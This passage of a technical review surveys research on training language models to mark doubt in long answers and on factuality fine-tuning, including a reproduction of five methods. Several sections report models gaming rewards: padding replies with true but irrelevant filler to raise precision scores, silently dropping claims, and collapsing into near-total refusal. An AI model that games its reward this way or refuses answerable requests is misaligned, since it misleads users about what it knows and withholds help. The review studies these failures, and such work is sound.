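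The second stage used reinforcement learning. A simulated reader, built from two small models, used the paragraph to list possible answers to the original trivia question and give each a probability. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave the right answer, so 60% gave a reward of −0.5 and 5% gave −3.0. The average reward was highest when the paragraph conveyed the model's true chance of being right. Calling several answers certain could also have raised the reward, so the researchers added a penalty for probabilities that did not add up to 100%.

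Readers' forecasts were better calibrated after this training than after training for factuality alone, with similar or better accuracy. This held on TriviaQA with both simulated and human readers, and on quiz, science and biomedical questions with simulated readers. Band and colleagues also asked the model to write biographies of 500 people, a task it had not been trained on, and checked each claim. The claims were better calibrated and more accurate than those of models trained only for factuality.

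The biography result is evidence that a short checkable answer can help teach calibration across a paragraph, because the reward depended on only one fact per text. But before any reinforcement learning, the first stage had already taught the model to attach confidence to claims throughout a text, and its biographies were fairly well calibrated. The first-stage model's biographies were also more accurate than those of the model trained with rewards for factuality, but Band and colleagues attribute this to a larger share of correct, less precise claims.

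### Two stages for teaching hedges

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoGU*, trained models on paragraphs checked claim by claim. The long-only training in *UNCLE* is based on this approach. *LoGU* distinguishes two faults: uncertainty suppression, where the model hardly ever expresses doubt, and uncertainty misalignment, where it expresses doubt about facts it knows.

The good and bad example texts had the same form as in *UNCLE*. GPT-4o rewrote some of the wrong claims in a model's own replies as specific admissions, such as "I am not sure when she was born". Supervised fine-tuning on these texts targeted suppression. To address misalignment, the researchers used DPO to teach the model to prefer the good version to its original reply, and the original to the bad version. The bad version hedged correct claims instead of wrong ones. With DPO alone, the model did not learn to express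 doubt effectively.

The researchers capped the share of hedged claims to keep the text readable. Under a 20% cap, a biography with 12 correct claims and eight wrong ones is rewritten to state the 12 correct claims, hedge three of the wrong ones and leave out the other five. The matching bad example states the eight wrong claims and hedges two of the correct ones. The training therefore rewards accuracy, silent omission and well-placed doubt.

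The claim counts for Mistral-7B's biographies show the result. These are averages per biography.

| | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Claims expressing doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.7 | 27.9 | not reported |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.6 | 11.4 | 3.8 |
| After DPO as well | 12.3 | 6.5 | 6.3 |

Accuracy among firm claims rose from 38.8% to 65.4%. The trained model made about 21 fewer errors and about five fewer correct claims per biography. It expressed doubt only about six times, so at least 15 of those errors disappeared rather than being marked as doubtful. Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 51.9% to 71.4%.

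Yang and colleagues also measured how often the model's doubt was justified, counting it as justified if the model failed a short question about the same fact. On biographies, Llama's doubt was justified 70.9% of the time after both stages of training, against 69.1% for an untrained Llama with ten examples of hedged answers in its prompt. Training was hardly better than prompting on this measure, although it cut errors from 11.7 to 4.8 per biography. Prompted models tended to write vague remarks about a person's early life, while trained ones named the missing detail, often a date.

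In another test, the researchers trained Llama on texts built from Mistral's mistakes. Llama's accuracy on biographies was 69.2%, only 2.2 points lower than when the texts were built from its own mistakes. Either the two models lack many of the same facts, or much of the training teaches caution about kinds of claims that models often get wrong, such as dates.

The training data came from the same three collections as the main tests: biographies, the LongFact questions, and WildHallu, a set of people and things that users had mentioned to chatbots. The researchers used ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need long answers, as an outside test. Accuracy on ASQA rose from 77.9% to 87.3% for Llama and from 71.3% to 84.3% for Mistral. Human raters found texts most helpful when they were built for a 20% share of hedges. Helpfulness and fluency fell at 60%.

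### A score after every sentence

A hedge such as "I am not sure" expresses doubt but not how much. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B to put a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. The training penalises a high score on a false sentence, not the false sentence itself, so the model can leave its errors in the text if it gives them low scores.

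A checker grades each sentence from 0 to 10 against evidence. If f is the grade and c is the model's confidence, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the main part of the reward is the average over sentences of

f × log c + (1 − f) × log(1 − c)

This reward is highest when the confidence c equals the grade f. For a sentence with a grade of 0.5, a confidence of 0.5 gives −0.69 and a confidence of 0.9 gives −1.20. The researchers used this reward with GRPO, with a copy of the model as the checker. They also tried DPO on pairs of texts with identical sentences. One text had the right confidence scores and the other had random wrong ones, so the model could learn only about confidence from the comparison.

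They trained on about 6,300 WildHallu entries and tested on the rest of WildHallu, on 183 biographies and on a long-answer version of PopQA, which covers people, cities, films and companies. The table gives Llama's results on the biographies when it wrote the text and the scores together. LUQ, an earlier method, samples several replies and measures how well they agree. Rank correlation measures whether sentences with higher confidence are also more accurate, and 1 is a perfect match.

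| Method | Brier score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 0.209 | 0.01 |
| LUQ | 0.200 | 0.64 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.166 | 0.59 |
| GRPO | 0.101 | 0.69 |
| DPO | 0.092 | 0.67 |

Reinforcement learning mainly corrected the size of the scores. Supervised fine-tuning had already taught the model to rank its sentences nearly as well as LUQ did. The trained models also processed the WildHallu test set about 20 times faster than LUQ, because they did not need to sample extra replies.

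The texts kept roughly their original length and accuracy, so LoVeC gives readers more information about errors without removing them. But with one score per sentence, readers cannot tell a sentence with a correct birthplace and a wrong birth year from a sentence with one claim the model is unsure of, because both should get a middling score. Sentences that mix correct and incorrect claims were common in the biographies that Min and colleagues checked.

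LoVeC's training also helped on short answers. Zhang and colleagues report that its models' calibration error and AUROC on TriviaQA were competitive with those of other methods. The models came close to a method that uses reinforcement learning on short answers, although LoVeC used less training data and no short questions. This agrees with *UNCLE*, where training on long answers also led models to express more doubt on short questions. Neither result shows that training on short answers teaches models to express doubt in long ones.

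### Claim confidence learned from final answers

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closer to addressing that question in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems to state a confidence for every step of its solution, while checking only the final answer.

They first tried the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues had proposed for tests, which states a confidence threshold t in the prompt. This failed in training. The model refused about as often regardless of the threshold, and it refused too much even at t = 0, where wrong answers lose no points.

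They then had the model state a confidence p and averaged the reward over all thresholds, treating each as equally likely. If v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the result is v − (p − v)², which is one point for being right minus the Brier penalty. This reward no longer depends on a threshold in the prompt, and anyone using the model can later choose a threshold and withhold answers whose confidence is below it.

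To extend this to individual steps, the researchers had to combine the steps' confidences into one, because only the final answer had a label. They tried two methods, multiplying the confidences and taking the lowest. Suppose a solution has ten steps, each marked 80%, and the final answer is wrong. The product is about 11%, so the model gets only a small penalty even though every step is overconfident. The minimum is 80%, so the model can reduce the penalty only by lowering its confidence in at least one step, which encourages it to find its weakest step.

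On BeyondAIME, 100 very hard competition problems, GPT-5 judged whether each step was right. The AUROC of the step confidences rose from 0.617 before training to 0.741 with the product rule and 0.788 with the minimum rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model that was only prompted for confidence, scored 0.719. With the minimum rule, calibration error fell from 0.456 to 0.258, still well above Gemini's 0.130. Gemini got 89% of its steps right, so it could be well calibrated by being confident throughout.

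This is good evidence that rewarding one checkable answer can teach a model to grade the parts of a longer text. But the method relies on the answer depending on the parts. A wrong step in a mathematics problem usually makes the final answer wrong, so the answer gives some information about each step. Biographies lack this link, since getting the botanist's birthplace wrong has no effect on whether the birth year is correct.

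Wu and colleagues also tested the model on SimpleQA, without any training on factual questions. Here it gave one confidence for the whole short answer. AUROC rose from 0.561 to 0.704, and calibration error fell from 0.821 to 0.459. That error is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.451 but clearly higher than Grok-4's 0.307, though the paper describes it as on par with both. The trained model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, so an error of 0.459 suggests that its average confidence was still about 50%. It had learned to rank its answers better but remained badly overconfident about facts. The test did not cover separate confidences for the claims in a factual paragraph.

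### CURE: a list of claims and a threshold

Liu and Wang's CURE, published in April 2026, trains models directly on factual text. The model first reasons about the request and estimates its confidence in each fact it might include. It then writes a numbered list of self-contained claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. CURE drops claims below a confidence threshold, and the model writes the final answer from the rest, with the confidence beside each claim.

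Training has several steps:

1. Llama 3.1 8B produces examples in this format. VeriScore checks the claims, and a larger model corrects the confidences to above 0.8 for supported claims, about 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones. The model is fine-tuned on the corrected examples.
2. A first round of reinforcement learning rewards claims that are relevant, that a checker can verify on their own, and that match the preceding reasoning.
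3. The model writes four replies to each prompt. The researchers take the one with the worst Brier score and have the larger model correct its confidences while leaving the claims unchanged. DPO then trains the model to prefer the corrected version.
4. A final round of GRPO applies the per-claim reward described earlier, with its charge of 0.6 for every claim. It updates only the words of the claims, and leaves out the words and numbers that express confidence.

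The last two steps separate calibration from factuality because the joint reward described earlier made nearly all confidences very high. Liu and Wang attribute the high confidences to the growing majority of correct claims and to GRPO, which compares whole replies. Replies differ far more in how many claims are correct than in how well the confidences match the claims' accuracy.

The joint reward they tried can favor a reply whose confidence scores don't help identify its errors. Suppose one reply makes ten claims, gets eight right and marks all ten 90%. Another gets five right and marks each right claim 100% and each wrong one 0%. The first earns 10.3 points and the second 9.0. In step 3, the two texts being compared contain the same claims, so the preference can only concern confidence.

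Experiments on FactBench, a set of prompts that tend to draw out false claims, support the separation, but by a modest margin. Joint training with 16 replies per prompt and a correction for right claims being in the majority reached an AUROC of 0.621. Training for calibration alone with GRPO reached 0.602, so separating the two aims did not help by itself. DPO reached 0.648, and the full method reached 0.667. Even with the full method, a right claim ranks below a wrong one about a third of the time.

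The table shows each stage's effect on biographies. The untrained model did not state its confidence, so its confidence is calculated from the probabilities of its words.

| Training so far | Claims right | Calibration error (ECE) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 0.124 | 0.691 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 51.5% | 0.361 | 0.620 |
| First round of reinforcement learning | 49.2% | 0.438 | 0.618 |
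| DPO for calibration | 64.7% | 0.195 | 0.688 |
| GRPO for factuality | 65.9% | 0.189 | 0.676 |

The share of correct claims rose by 20 points, but the confidences were no better than the untrained model's. Calibration error rose from 0.124 to 0.189, and AUROC fell slightly. Liu and Wang suggest that the untrained model looks well calibrated because it gives uniformly low confidence on a task where it is often wrong. This may explain its lower calibration error, but not its higher AUROC, since uniform confidence would give an AUROC of 0.5. CURE did improve AUROC on FactBench, from 0.541 to 0.667, and on LongFact, from 0.591 to 0.669.

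Most of the gain in accuracy came during the DPO stage, although the two texts in each pair contained the same claims. Liu and Wang take this as a sign that better calibration also helps a model write accurate text. The threshold may also have contributed, because it can remove false claims only once the model gives them low confidence.

Liu and Wang set the threshold at 0.8. If the confidences are accurate, this is the right choice for a reader for whom one false claim is as bad as losing four true ones (0.8 / 0.2 = 4). The training reward, by contrast, favours any claim that is more than 60% likely to be right. Training therefore encourages claims that are 60% to 80% likely to be right, which the threshold then removes. Users can recover these claims by lowering the threshold, without retraining the model.

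Accuracy can also rise because claims become vaguer. One example that Liu and Wang wrote for the model is about the Haymarket Riot, a labour protest in Chicago in 1886. The claim that police killed two demonstrators the day before has a confidence of 0.4, while the claim that they killed several has 0.95. With a threshold of 0.8, only the vaguer claim remains. This is sensible if the exact number is in dispute, but the reader does not learn that CURE dropped a specific number. CURE removes the most doubtful claims without telling the reader, and the final text gives confidences only for the rest.

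It is less clear how much true information the threshold removes. Liu and Wang measured recall on FactRBench, which supplies a reference list of claims for each prompt, and found it competitive with the untrained model's. They did not measure recall on biographies. The results also depend on the model. When they applied CURE to Qwen3-4B, accuracy on FactBench rose from 53.2% to 80.4%, but only 24.6% of the claims in its biographies were correct after training.

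### Confidence that matches the model's own consistency

All the methods above compare confidence with the truth. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) mainly compares it with how often the model gives the same answer when sampled repeatedly. If the model gives 1847 as the botanist's birth year in nine samples out of ten, it should state the year with about 90% confidence, whether or not the year is right. The researchers call this faithful calibration.

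The model writes a confidence after each sentence, and GRPO rewards it for matching its own consistency, with smaller rewards for accuracy, factual calibration and format. The new part is a self-assessment, in which the model estimates after each reply what share of its confidences matched. Among replies that score above their group's average on matching, those with more accurate estimates have more influence on training. The researchers multiply each such reply's advantage on the matching reward by 1 + Z, where Z is 1 minus the squared difference between the estimated and actual shares. If 80% of the confidences in a reply matched, an estimate of 80% doubles the advantage, while an estimate of 10% multiplies it by only 1.51.

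The researchers trained on 2,000 questions from PopQA and tested on ten datasets, including SimpleQA, multiple-choice questions and mathematics. They scored the match from 0 to 1 and averaged it over the ten datasets. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.60 to 0.84, compared with 0.77 under ordinary reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B rose from 0.54 to 0.83, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 0.51. In a separate step, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite turned the confidence numbers into hedges such as "probably", which left the scores little changed at 0.82 and 0.83.

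Training on one set of factual questions improved sentence-by-sentence confidence on quite different tasks, including long mathematical solutions. Liu and colleagues got similar results when they trained on mathematics or unanswerable questions instead. Unlike biography tests, these tests did not score factual paragraphs claim by claim.

Confidence that closely matches a model's consistency also doesn't guarantee that its confident claims are true. A model that has learned a wrong birth year and repeats it every time would be perfectly faithful if it stated that year without hedging. The new method improved Llama's Brier score, which compares confidence with accuracy, from 0.33 to 0.26, while ordinary reinforcement learning improved it to 0.20.

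## Factuality fine-tuning, and what a reproduction found

The methods in the previous section teach a model to mark its doubts. Most work on the accuracy of long text instead rewards a model when a larger share of its claims is supported, with no reward for flagging doubtful ones. A model trained this way can still become more cautious, but it does so by leaving claims out.

### Preferring the more accurate text

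Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) built an early version of factuality fine-tuning in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They scored every claim in a model's texts for truthfulness. They then paired texts written for the same prompt, and the one with the higher average score became the preferred text in a DPO pair. In the earlier 20-claim example, this rule favours the shorter biography, although it silently drops three supported claims along with the five unsupported ones. The scores came either from reference texts or from the model's own probabilities. Probabilities require no references, but using them also gives high scores to false claims that the model is confident about.

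Later methods refined the preference pairs. *FLAME* (2024) pairs the most and least accurate of several replies to requests that need facts, and adds separate pairs for following instructions. *Mask-DPO* (2025) labels each sentence correct or incorrect, then trains only on the correct sentences of the preferred text and the incorrect sentences of the rejected text. Ordinary DPO, by contrast, would also make the preferred text's errors more likely.

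Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) propose in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that such training can produce caution because a model facing a question beyond its knowledge falls back on the answers it was fine-tuned to give to unfamiliar questions. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on trivia with "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar questions, and the model declined more often as test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels regardless of familiarity, refusals no longer depended on familiarity. Training and test questions came from the same collection, so this is evidence about caution within one format.

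For biographies and plot summaries, Kang and colleagues gave +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one, so the break-even confidence is 0.6, as in CURE. Checking every text was too slow, so they trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict the reward. The reward model can also be wrong about unfamiliar subjects, and they argue that overestimates do the most harm because they encourage the language model to make things up.

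To fix this, they trained the reward model on texts by Llama 2 7B, the model it was built on. On subjects unfamiliar to Llama, these texts contain mostly errors and earn low rewards, so the reward model learns to give unfamiliar material low scores. They called this a conservative reward model. For comparison, they trained a standard one on texts by GPT-3.5, which may include facts that Llama can't recognise.

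| Training | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The model trained with conservative rewards wrote at least as many true facts as the supervised model, but its text became less informative on unfamiliar subjects. Asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, the supervised model described a yellow dog and a boy named Jimmy. The conservative-reward model wrote a single sentence about short films with puppets, without indicating that it had little more information.

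### Rewards for detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, use reinforcement learning on whole texts, with VeriScore checking the claims during training. They call S / (1 + T) the factual precision term and add two others:

reward = S / (1 + T) + λ log(1 + S) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the reply to a reference reply, otherwise 0)

The second term rewards detail, and the third is meant to keep the reply relevant. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over six sets of long-form prompts.

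| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per reply | Unsupported claims per reply | Replies judged better than the untrained model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

The version with the most supported claims for its length was the least liked. Chen and colleagues found that it had added general statements that were true but irrelevant. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes identified him as an immigration attorney, wrote that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

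Chen and colleagues also warn that rewarding precision alone shortens text, but the table shows an increase in supported claims. The extra 1 in the denominator may be part of the reason, since a text with five claims, all correct, gets a reward of 5/6, or 0.83, while one with 50 correct claims and no errors gets 50/51, or 0.98.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* addresses omission by rewarding the model for stating facts it is able to state. For each training prompt, the researchers sampled eight replies from the model before training, checked the claims against Wikipedia and turned the supported ones into a checklist. During training, a reply can agree with each checklist fact, contradict it or leave it out. A reply that gets six of ten facts right, contradicts two and leaves out two has a recall of 0.6 and a precision of 0.75. If it also leaves out the two contradicted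 facts, precision rises to 1 and recall stays at 0.6. The reward therefore favors leaving out errors, while leaving out a fact the model could have stated lowers recall. A separate truthfulness model scores all the claims in the reply.

The researchers varied the weights of these rewards when training Qwen2.5-14B. On LongWiki, a set of long-form prompts, the truthfulness reward alone raised precision from 0.435 to 0.724 but cut recall from 0.661 to 0.369. The checklist reward alone left both nearly unchanged. The best mixture reached a precision of 0.552 and a recall of 0.681. This is good evidence that the loss of true facts comes from the choice of reward rather than from factuality training as such. The mixture still doesn't reward a model for telling the reader what it left out.

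### Training on text the model believes

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) changes the training text instead of the reward. The researchers compared fine-tuning on Wikipedia text with fine-tuning on a model's own texts after removing doubtful claims. One filter kept claims that Wikipedia supported, and another kept claims that a probe predicted to be true from the model's internal activations. The researchers treat the probe's predictions as what the model believes. If no claims were left, they replaced the text with a refusal.

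Training on a model's own texts, filtered by the probe, gave the highest share of supported claims in nearly every comparison, even though the Wikipedia filter produced more accurate training text. For Mistral-7B's biographies, the share rose from 29.6% to 76.6%. But the average biography shrank from 63.1 claims to 10.5, so correct claims fell from roughly 19 to 8 and incorrect ones from roughly 44 to 2 or 3. The model also refused 29.3% of requests, up from 1.2%.

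To test the effect of length, the researchers kept a random selection of claims in the training texts, as many as the other versions kept. This raised the share of supported claims to 53.4%, about half of the full gain. Brevity may not explain all of that half, because the number of claims kept depended on how many had passed the filters, so texts about unfamiliar subjects were probably shorter or became refusals.

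Vagueness was also a factor. The researchers compared about 100 biography claims on which the two filters disagreed. Claims that only the probe accepted tended to be less detailed than those that only Wikipedia supported, and in most comparisons they were significantly shorter. The comparison covers only the training text, but if models learn from it to write "she taught in Austria" instead of naming a school and a year, their accuracy rises and the reader learns less.

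The study also tested whether the effects of training on one subject carried over to others. The share of supported claims rose in every such test on Mistral. The results for refusals were different, as the table shows for models trained on probe-filtered text.

| Training texts | Biographies refused | Plot summaries refused | Medical definitions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 29.3% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
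| Plot summaries | 44.5% | 32.2% | 0.7% |
| Medical definitions | 3.1% | 0.7% | 18.3% |

The model trained on plots refused many biographies, but the model trained on biographies refused hardly any plots. All of these tasks call for long text, so open refusal can fail to carry over between subjects even when the format stays the same. The 18.3% figure is unreliable because refusals in that test varied widely between runs.

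### Rebuilding five methods

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026) is the first independent reproduction of five factuality methods. Three learn from long text and two from short questions.

| Method | Learns from | What the training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Long text | The more accurate of several replies |
| FactAlign | Long text | Replies with an above-average F1@100, and supported sentences |
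| FactGRPO, by Chen and colleagues | Long text | Supported claims, with a small bonus for relevance |
| KnowRL | Short questions | Right answers and, to a lesser degree, refusals |
| FAITH | Short questions | Right answers, or refusals when the model seems not to know |

FAITH samples several answers to each question, uses their agreement to estimate whether the model can answer correctly, and adds this estimate to the prompt. It then uses reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on the estimate.

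The researchers first tried to repeat each method's published results in its original setting, and none reproduced in full. For FLAME, they retrained Llama 2 70B, and the factuality-trained model beat the one with standard training by 2.6 points on biographies, against a published 5.6. But a judge preferred its replies to the standard model's only 37.7% of the time, against a published 51.2%. FactAlign's released model beat its starting point by 2.7 points on F1@100, with 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones. When they retrained the method on a smaller model, the score fell by 2.6 points. They had left out a set of general training data, and the original paper also reported a small drop without it.

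FAITH is meant to teach models to refuse, but in the reproduction it produced no refusals on three of the four question sets and almost none on the other. Its estimator had classed between 17% and 56% of the questions as unknown. Reinforcement learning added 0.33 points of precision on average, compared with 1.20 in the original paper.

KnowRL's results depended heavily on the training settings. With the learning rate in the released code, which is ten times the paper's, or without the initial supervised stage, 97–100% of the model's replies were refusals by the end of training. With the supervised stage and the paper's settings, 0.2% were refusals.

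KnowRL's released model did reproduce its published gain on SimpleQA, where the accuracy score leaves out refused questions. Accuracy rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, close to the published rise from 1.92% to 4.56%. But refusals rose from 10.2% to 93.0% of the 500 questions. The original model answered 449 questions and got nine right, while the trained one answered 35 and got two right. Two right answers are too few to show that the trained model chose well which questions to answer.

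### One base model, four benchmarks

Amatya and colleagues then trained all five methods on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and tested them with the same prompts, judge and claim checker. For short answers, they used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA and 817 from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. For long text, they used 495 biographies and 253 fact-seeking instructions called Alpaca-Fact, scored with VeriScore. The SimpleQA counts below are calculated from the reported rates.

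| Model | SimpleQA: right | SimpleQA: wrong | SimpleQA: declined | TruthfulQA: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34 | 154 | 812 | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 32 | 117 | 851 | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 32 | 155 | 813 | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 32 | 146 | 822 | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 52 | 534 | 414 | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 49 | 951 | 0 | 17.0% |

No method was significantly more accurate than the untrained model on TruthfulQA or SimpleQA. FactGRPO and FAITH were much worse on TruthfulQA, and on SimpleQA both replaced hundreds of refusals with wrong answers. For FactGRPO, the supervised stage was responsible, since that stage alone reduced the share of SimpleQA questions the model declined from 81.2% to 41.6%. In *UNCLE*, training on long answers made models more cautious on short questions, but those answers contained explicit admissions of doubt, while FactGRPO's training texts were selected for their share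 of supported claims. Training on long text is therefore not enough by itself to make a model more cautious on short questions.

The results were closer together on long text, except for FAITH's. "Relevant claims only" is the precision after the researchers removed claims that did not address the request.

| Model | Claims per biography | Supported | Precision | Precision, relevant claims only | Alpaca-Fact precision |
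|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 58.2% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 10.1% |

Two gains were significant, both on biographies and counting only relevant claims. FAITH had higher precision, but its replies contained less than one claim on average. FactGRPO's F1@K was 0.342, compared with 0.325 for the untrained model. That gain was significant with K set to 20, but not at 23, the median after the researchers added another FactGRPO run to the pool.

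The untrained model's results are relevant to the botanist's case. It declined 81% of the SimpleQA questions, yet its biographies averaged 27.6 claims, about 15.6 of which a web search couldn't confirm. Some of those unconfirmed claims are true. The questions and biographies also cover different facts, so this isn't a paired comparison like *UNCLE*.

### Short-question training, long prompts

KnowRL and FAITH come closest to testing transfer, because they reward right answers and refusals on short questions. Neither made biographies more cautious.

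KnowRL's biographies became longer and less precise, with unsupported claims rising from 15.6 to 18.5. The supervised examples are more likely than the reward to have caused the decline, because precision had already fallen to 27.0% after the supervised stage alone, and reinforcement learning then raised it slightly, to 28.1%. Amatya and colleagues instead attribute the problem to the reward, because it was built for questions with a known answer and most of its terms stop working on open requests.

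KnowRL also hardly changed the model's caution on short questions, raising the share of SimpleQA questions it declined by only one point, to 82.2%. With so little added caution, the biography results cannot show whether caution learned on short questions carries over to long text. The released KnowRL model, which declined 93% of questions, would have been a better test, but the reported results for it cover only SimpleQA.

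FAITH instead cut the average biography from 274 words in the untrained model to three. The change happened in the supervised stage, whose examples are short answers such as a name or a date, and reinforcement learning did not reverse it. On the instructions, FAITH averaged 0.1 claims per reply. The biographies leave out nearly everything because the model learned to give short answers, not because it doubted particular facts, so counting missing facts as caution would be a mistake.

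These results show a drawback of training on short answers that did not appear in the *UNCLE* experiments. The training can teach a model to write short answers as well as to decide whether to answer. The results provide less evidence about abstention, because neither method made this model much more likely to decline to answer.

### Credit for true but irrelevant claims

VeriScore credits supported claims even when they are irrelevant to the request, which Amatya and colleagues call filler. For each method that wrote at length, they found filler in 178 to 223 of 490 biographies. Removing it lowered precision by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 points on Alpaca-Fact.

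FactGRPO's reward increased with the amount of filler. Asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model trained without the relevance term wrote that it was not sure it had any information about him. It then described what garden designers do, named three well-known ones and apologised again for knowing nothing about Suarez. The precision term gave this reply 0.93, the value for 13 supported claims out of 13. Asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model admitted doubt, wrote about the Shaolin Temple in China instead, and received a score of 0.84.

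In these replies, the model admits in the first sentence that it doesn't know the person, but the reward came from the general facts that followed. If the model had stopped there, and VeriScore had found no claims in that sentence, S / (1 + T) would have been 0 / 1. Because the same admission gets almost full marks when general facts follow it, the reward teaches the model to change the subject. The relevance term adds at most 0.1 in the released settings, and restoring it made no measurable difference in the reproduction's short training run.

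### How the scoring moves the results

Several evaluation choices mattered more than any method's gains. When the researchers checked claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the untrained model's precision on biographies fell from 35.1% to 14.0%, and FactGRPO and FLAME moved from below the untrained model to above it. Using a different judge for the short answers changed up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA and raised the untrained model's accuracy from 41.6% to 46.6%. FactGRPO and FAITH had large losses under both judges.

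Less visible evaluation choices also affected the scores. The untrained model's F1@K on biographies was 0.442 with K set at 5 and 0.331 with K set at 29. The researchers gave replies without any claims a precision of zero. Leaving those replies out raised FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact from 10.1% to 78.1%, with no change to the text. When the researchers ran VeriScore twice on the same replies, it extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of them.

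Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so it probably underestimates precision. The relevance filter also rejected too many claims. Only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant, so the losses of 4–15 points are an upper bound on the effect of filler. The researchers agreed on 78% of the verdicts about support, which limits how exact any of these figures can be.

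### How far the null results reach

The common benchmark does not show that the original methods fail at full scale. Amatya and colleagues trained only adapters, small sets of added weights, and left the original weights unchanged. They used one 8-billion-parameter model and trained it once with each method, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs. They ran FactGRPO for 400 reinforcement-learning steps, about 11% of the published number, and its reward stayed flat. FLAME's supervised stage is meant to use the model's own text, but here it used text by Llama 2 70B and by people.

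The shorter reinforcement-learning run cannot explain all of the gap for FactGRPO, because part of the gap appears before reinforcement learning begins. Chen and colleagues reported that the supervised stage alone raised precision on biographies from 25.9% to 36.5%. In the reproduction, the same stage raised it only from 35.1% to 35.3%. The adapters and the different sets of biographies may account for some of this difference.

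For all five methods, the supervised stage largely determined the format and length of the replies, and the later stage changed precision and F1@K by less than three points. A full-scale rerun could lead to a different conclusion about the rewards.

Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five groups about differences between their papers and released code. Only FAITH's developers had replied by the time the reproduction appeared. They supplied training data for a final retrieval stage that the reproduction had left out, and confirmed that the matching configuration was lost.

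## Requests of which the model can answer only part

Training on short questions, as in KnowRL and FAITH, teaches a model to choose between answering a question and declining it. Most requests for a biography have mixed answerability, meaning that the model can answer some parts but not the rest, so neither choice suits them.

A rough calculation suggests that models can often answer only part of a request. In the *UNCLE* tests, Llama-3-8B could supply about 61.5% of the facts. If each fact were independent of the others, it could supply all six facts in a six-part request about 5% of the time and none of them about 0.3% of the time, so about 94% of such requests would be partly answerable. The true share is probably lower, because a model that can supply one fact about a person can often supply others. But an open biography usually makes far more than six claims, which makes it less likely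 that the model can supply all of them or none.

A model can know only part of a single claim. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, give the example of a sentence that states Amelia Earhart's nationality, profession and exact date of birth. A model may be unsure of the day but sure of the month and year. The paper points out that removing the whole sentence can discard facts the model knows.

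### Four replies to the same request

Suppose a user asks where and when the botanist was born and who taught her, and the model can correctly give the place and the teacher but not the year. The table shows four possible replies, each scored in three ways.

| Reply | Reward for the whole answer | Points out of three | Score by part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the whole request | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Answers all three parts and invents the year | −1 | 2 | 1 |
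| Gives the place and teacher and leaves out the year | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Gives the place and teacher and admits not knowing the year | −1 | 2 | 2.5 |

The first score uses TruthRL's rewards with a grader that accepts only complete answers. A full refusal then earns the most, although the last reply is the most useful. If the grader counted the admission in the last reply as abstaining, that reply would earn 0, the same as the full refusal.

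*KGHaluBench* scores requests of this kind out of three points. One example asks for an overview of Robin Williams that includes his occupation, birthplace and children. Each correct fact earns a point, a wrong or missing fact earns nothing, and refusing the whole request earns one point. The overview must first pass a check that it is close enough to a reference description. If it passes, answering earns more than refusing, on average, when the model's chances of being right on the three facts add up to more than 1. Once the model decides to answer, a wrong guess scores the same as admitting it doesn't know a fact, so guessing gives the best expected score.

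The last column uses invented values to show how a score could separate all four replies. Each correct part scores 1, an admission scores 0.5 if the model lacks the fact, an invented fact scores −1, and silence or a needless refusal scores 0.

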